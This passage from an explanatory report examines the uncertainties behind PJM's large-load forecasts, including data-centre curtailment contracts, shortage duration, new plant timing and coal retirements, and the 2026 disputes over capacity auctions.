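- **How much of the forecast load arrives.** PJM is introducing stricter checks of large loads for its 2027 forecast, which normally comes out in February. In an August letter, Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), the state's consumer advocate asked PJM to prevent excessive prices in the next auction and cited both the new checks and growing local resistance to data centers.
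- **Whether data centers will sign contracts to be cut.** An informal promise is worth nothing in the formula. PJM needs an obligation that it can enforce, with metered results.
- **How long the shortages last.** In the Duke study, the average cut lasted about two hours, which many AI jobs could wait out. The low rating for ten-hour batteries suggests that PJM's worst winter shortages last far longer. A site would need generators and fuel for those, not just a pause in its work.
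- **How fast new plants can open.** If the 57 GW of approved projects in PJM opens within a few years, flexible load needs only to bridge the gap. If most of it stays on paper, the gap grows.
- **When old plants close.** Another year like the last one, with 3.5 GW less accredited coal on offer, would cancel the capacity from about 4.5 GW of new combined-cycle plants.

People disagree about how much new generation is needed partly because they consider different timescales. In regions with spare generation, flexible data centers and batteries could plausibly cover growth for several years, but cutting use in a few hours would fall far short of meeting PJM's forecast for 2040. Financial interests also contribute to the disagreement, since developers of new plants gain from high forecasts, while data center companies gain if other customers share the cost of capacity.

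PJM is trying to buy new capacity while the forecast is still in dispute. On July 31, 2026, it asked FERC to approve a one-time auction to fill a capacity shortfall. While PJM's board was still working on the plan, its staff had proposed buying about 6.8 GW, the shortfall from the July auction, Utility Dive reported. PJM's next regular auction, for 2029/30, is due in December. In November, the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone it until data centers were removed from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*). They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability.
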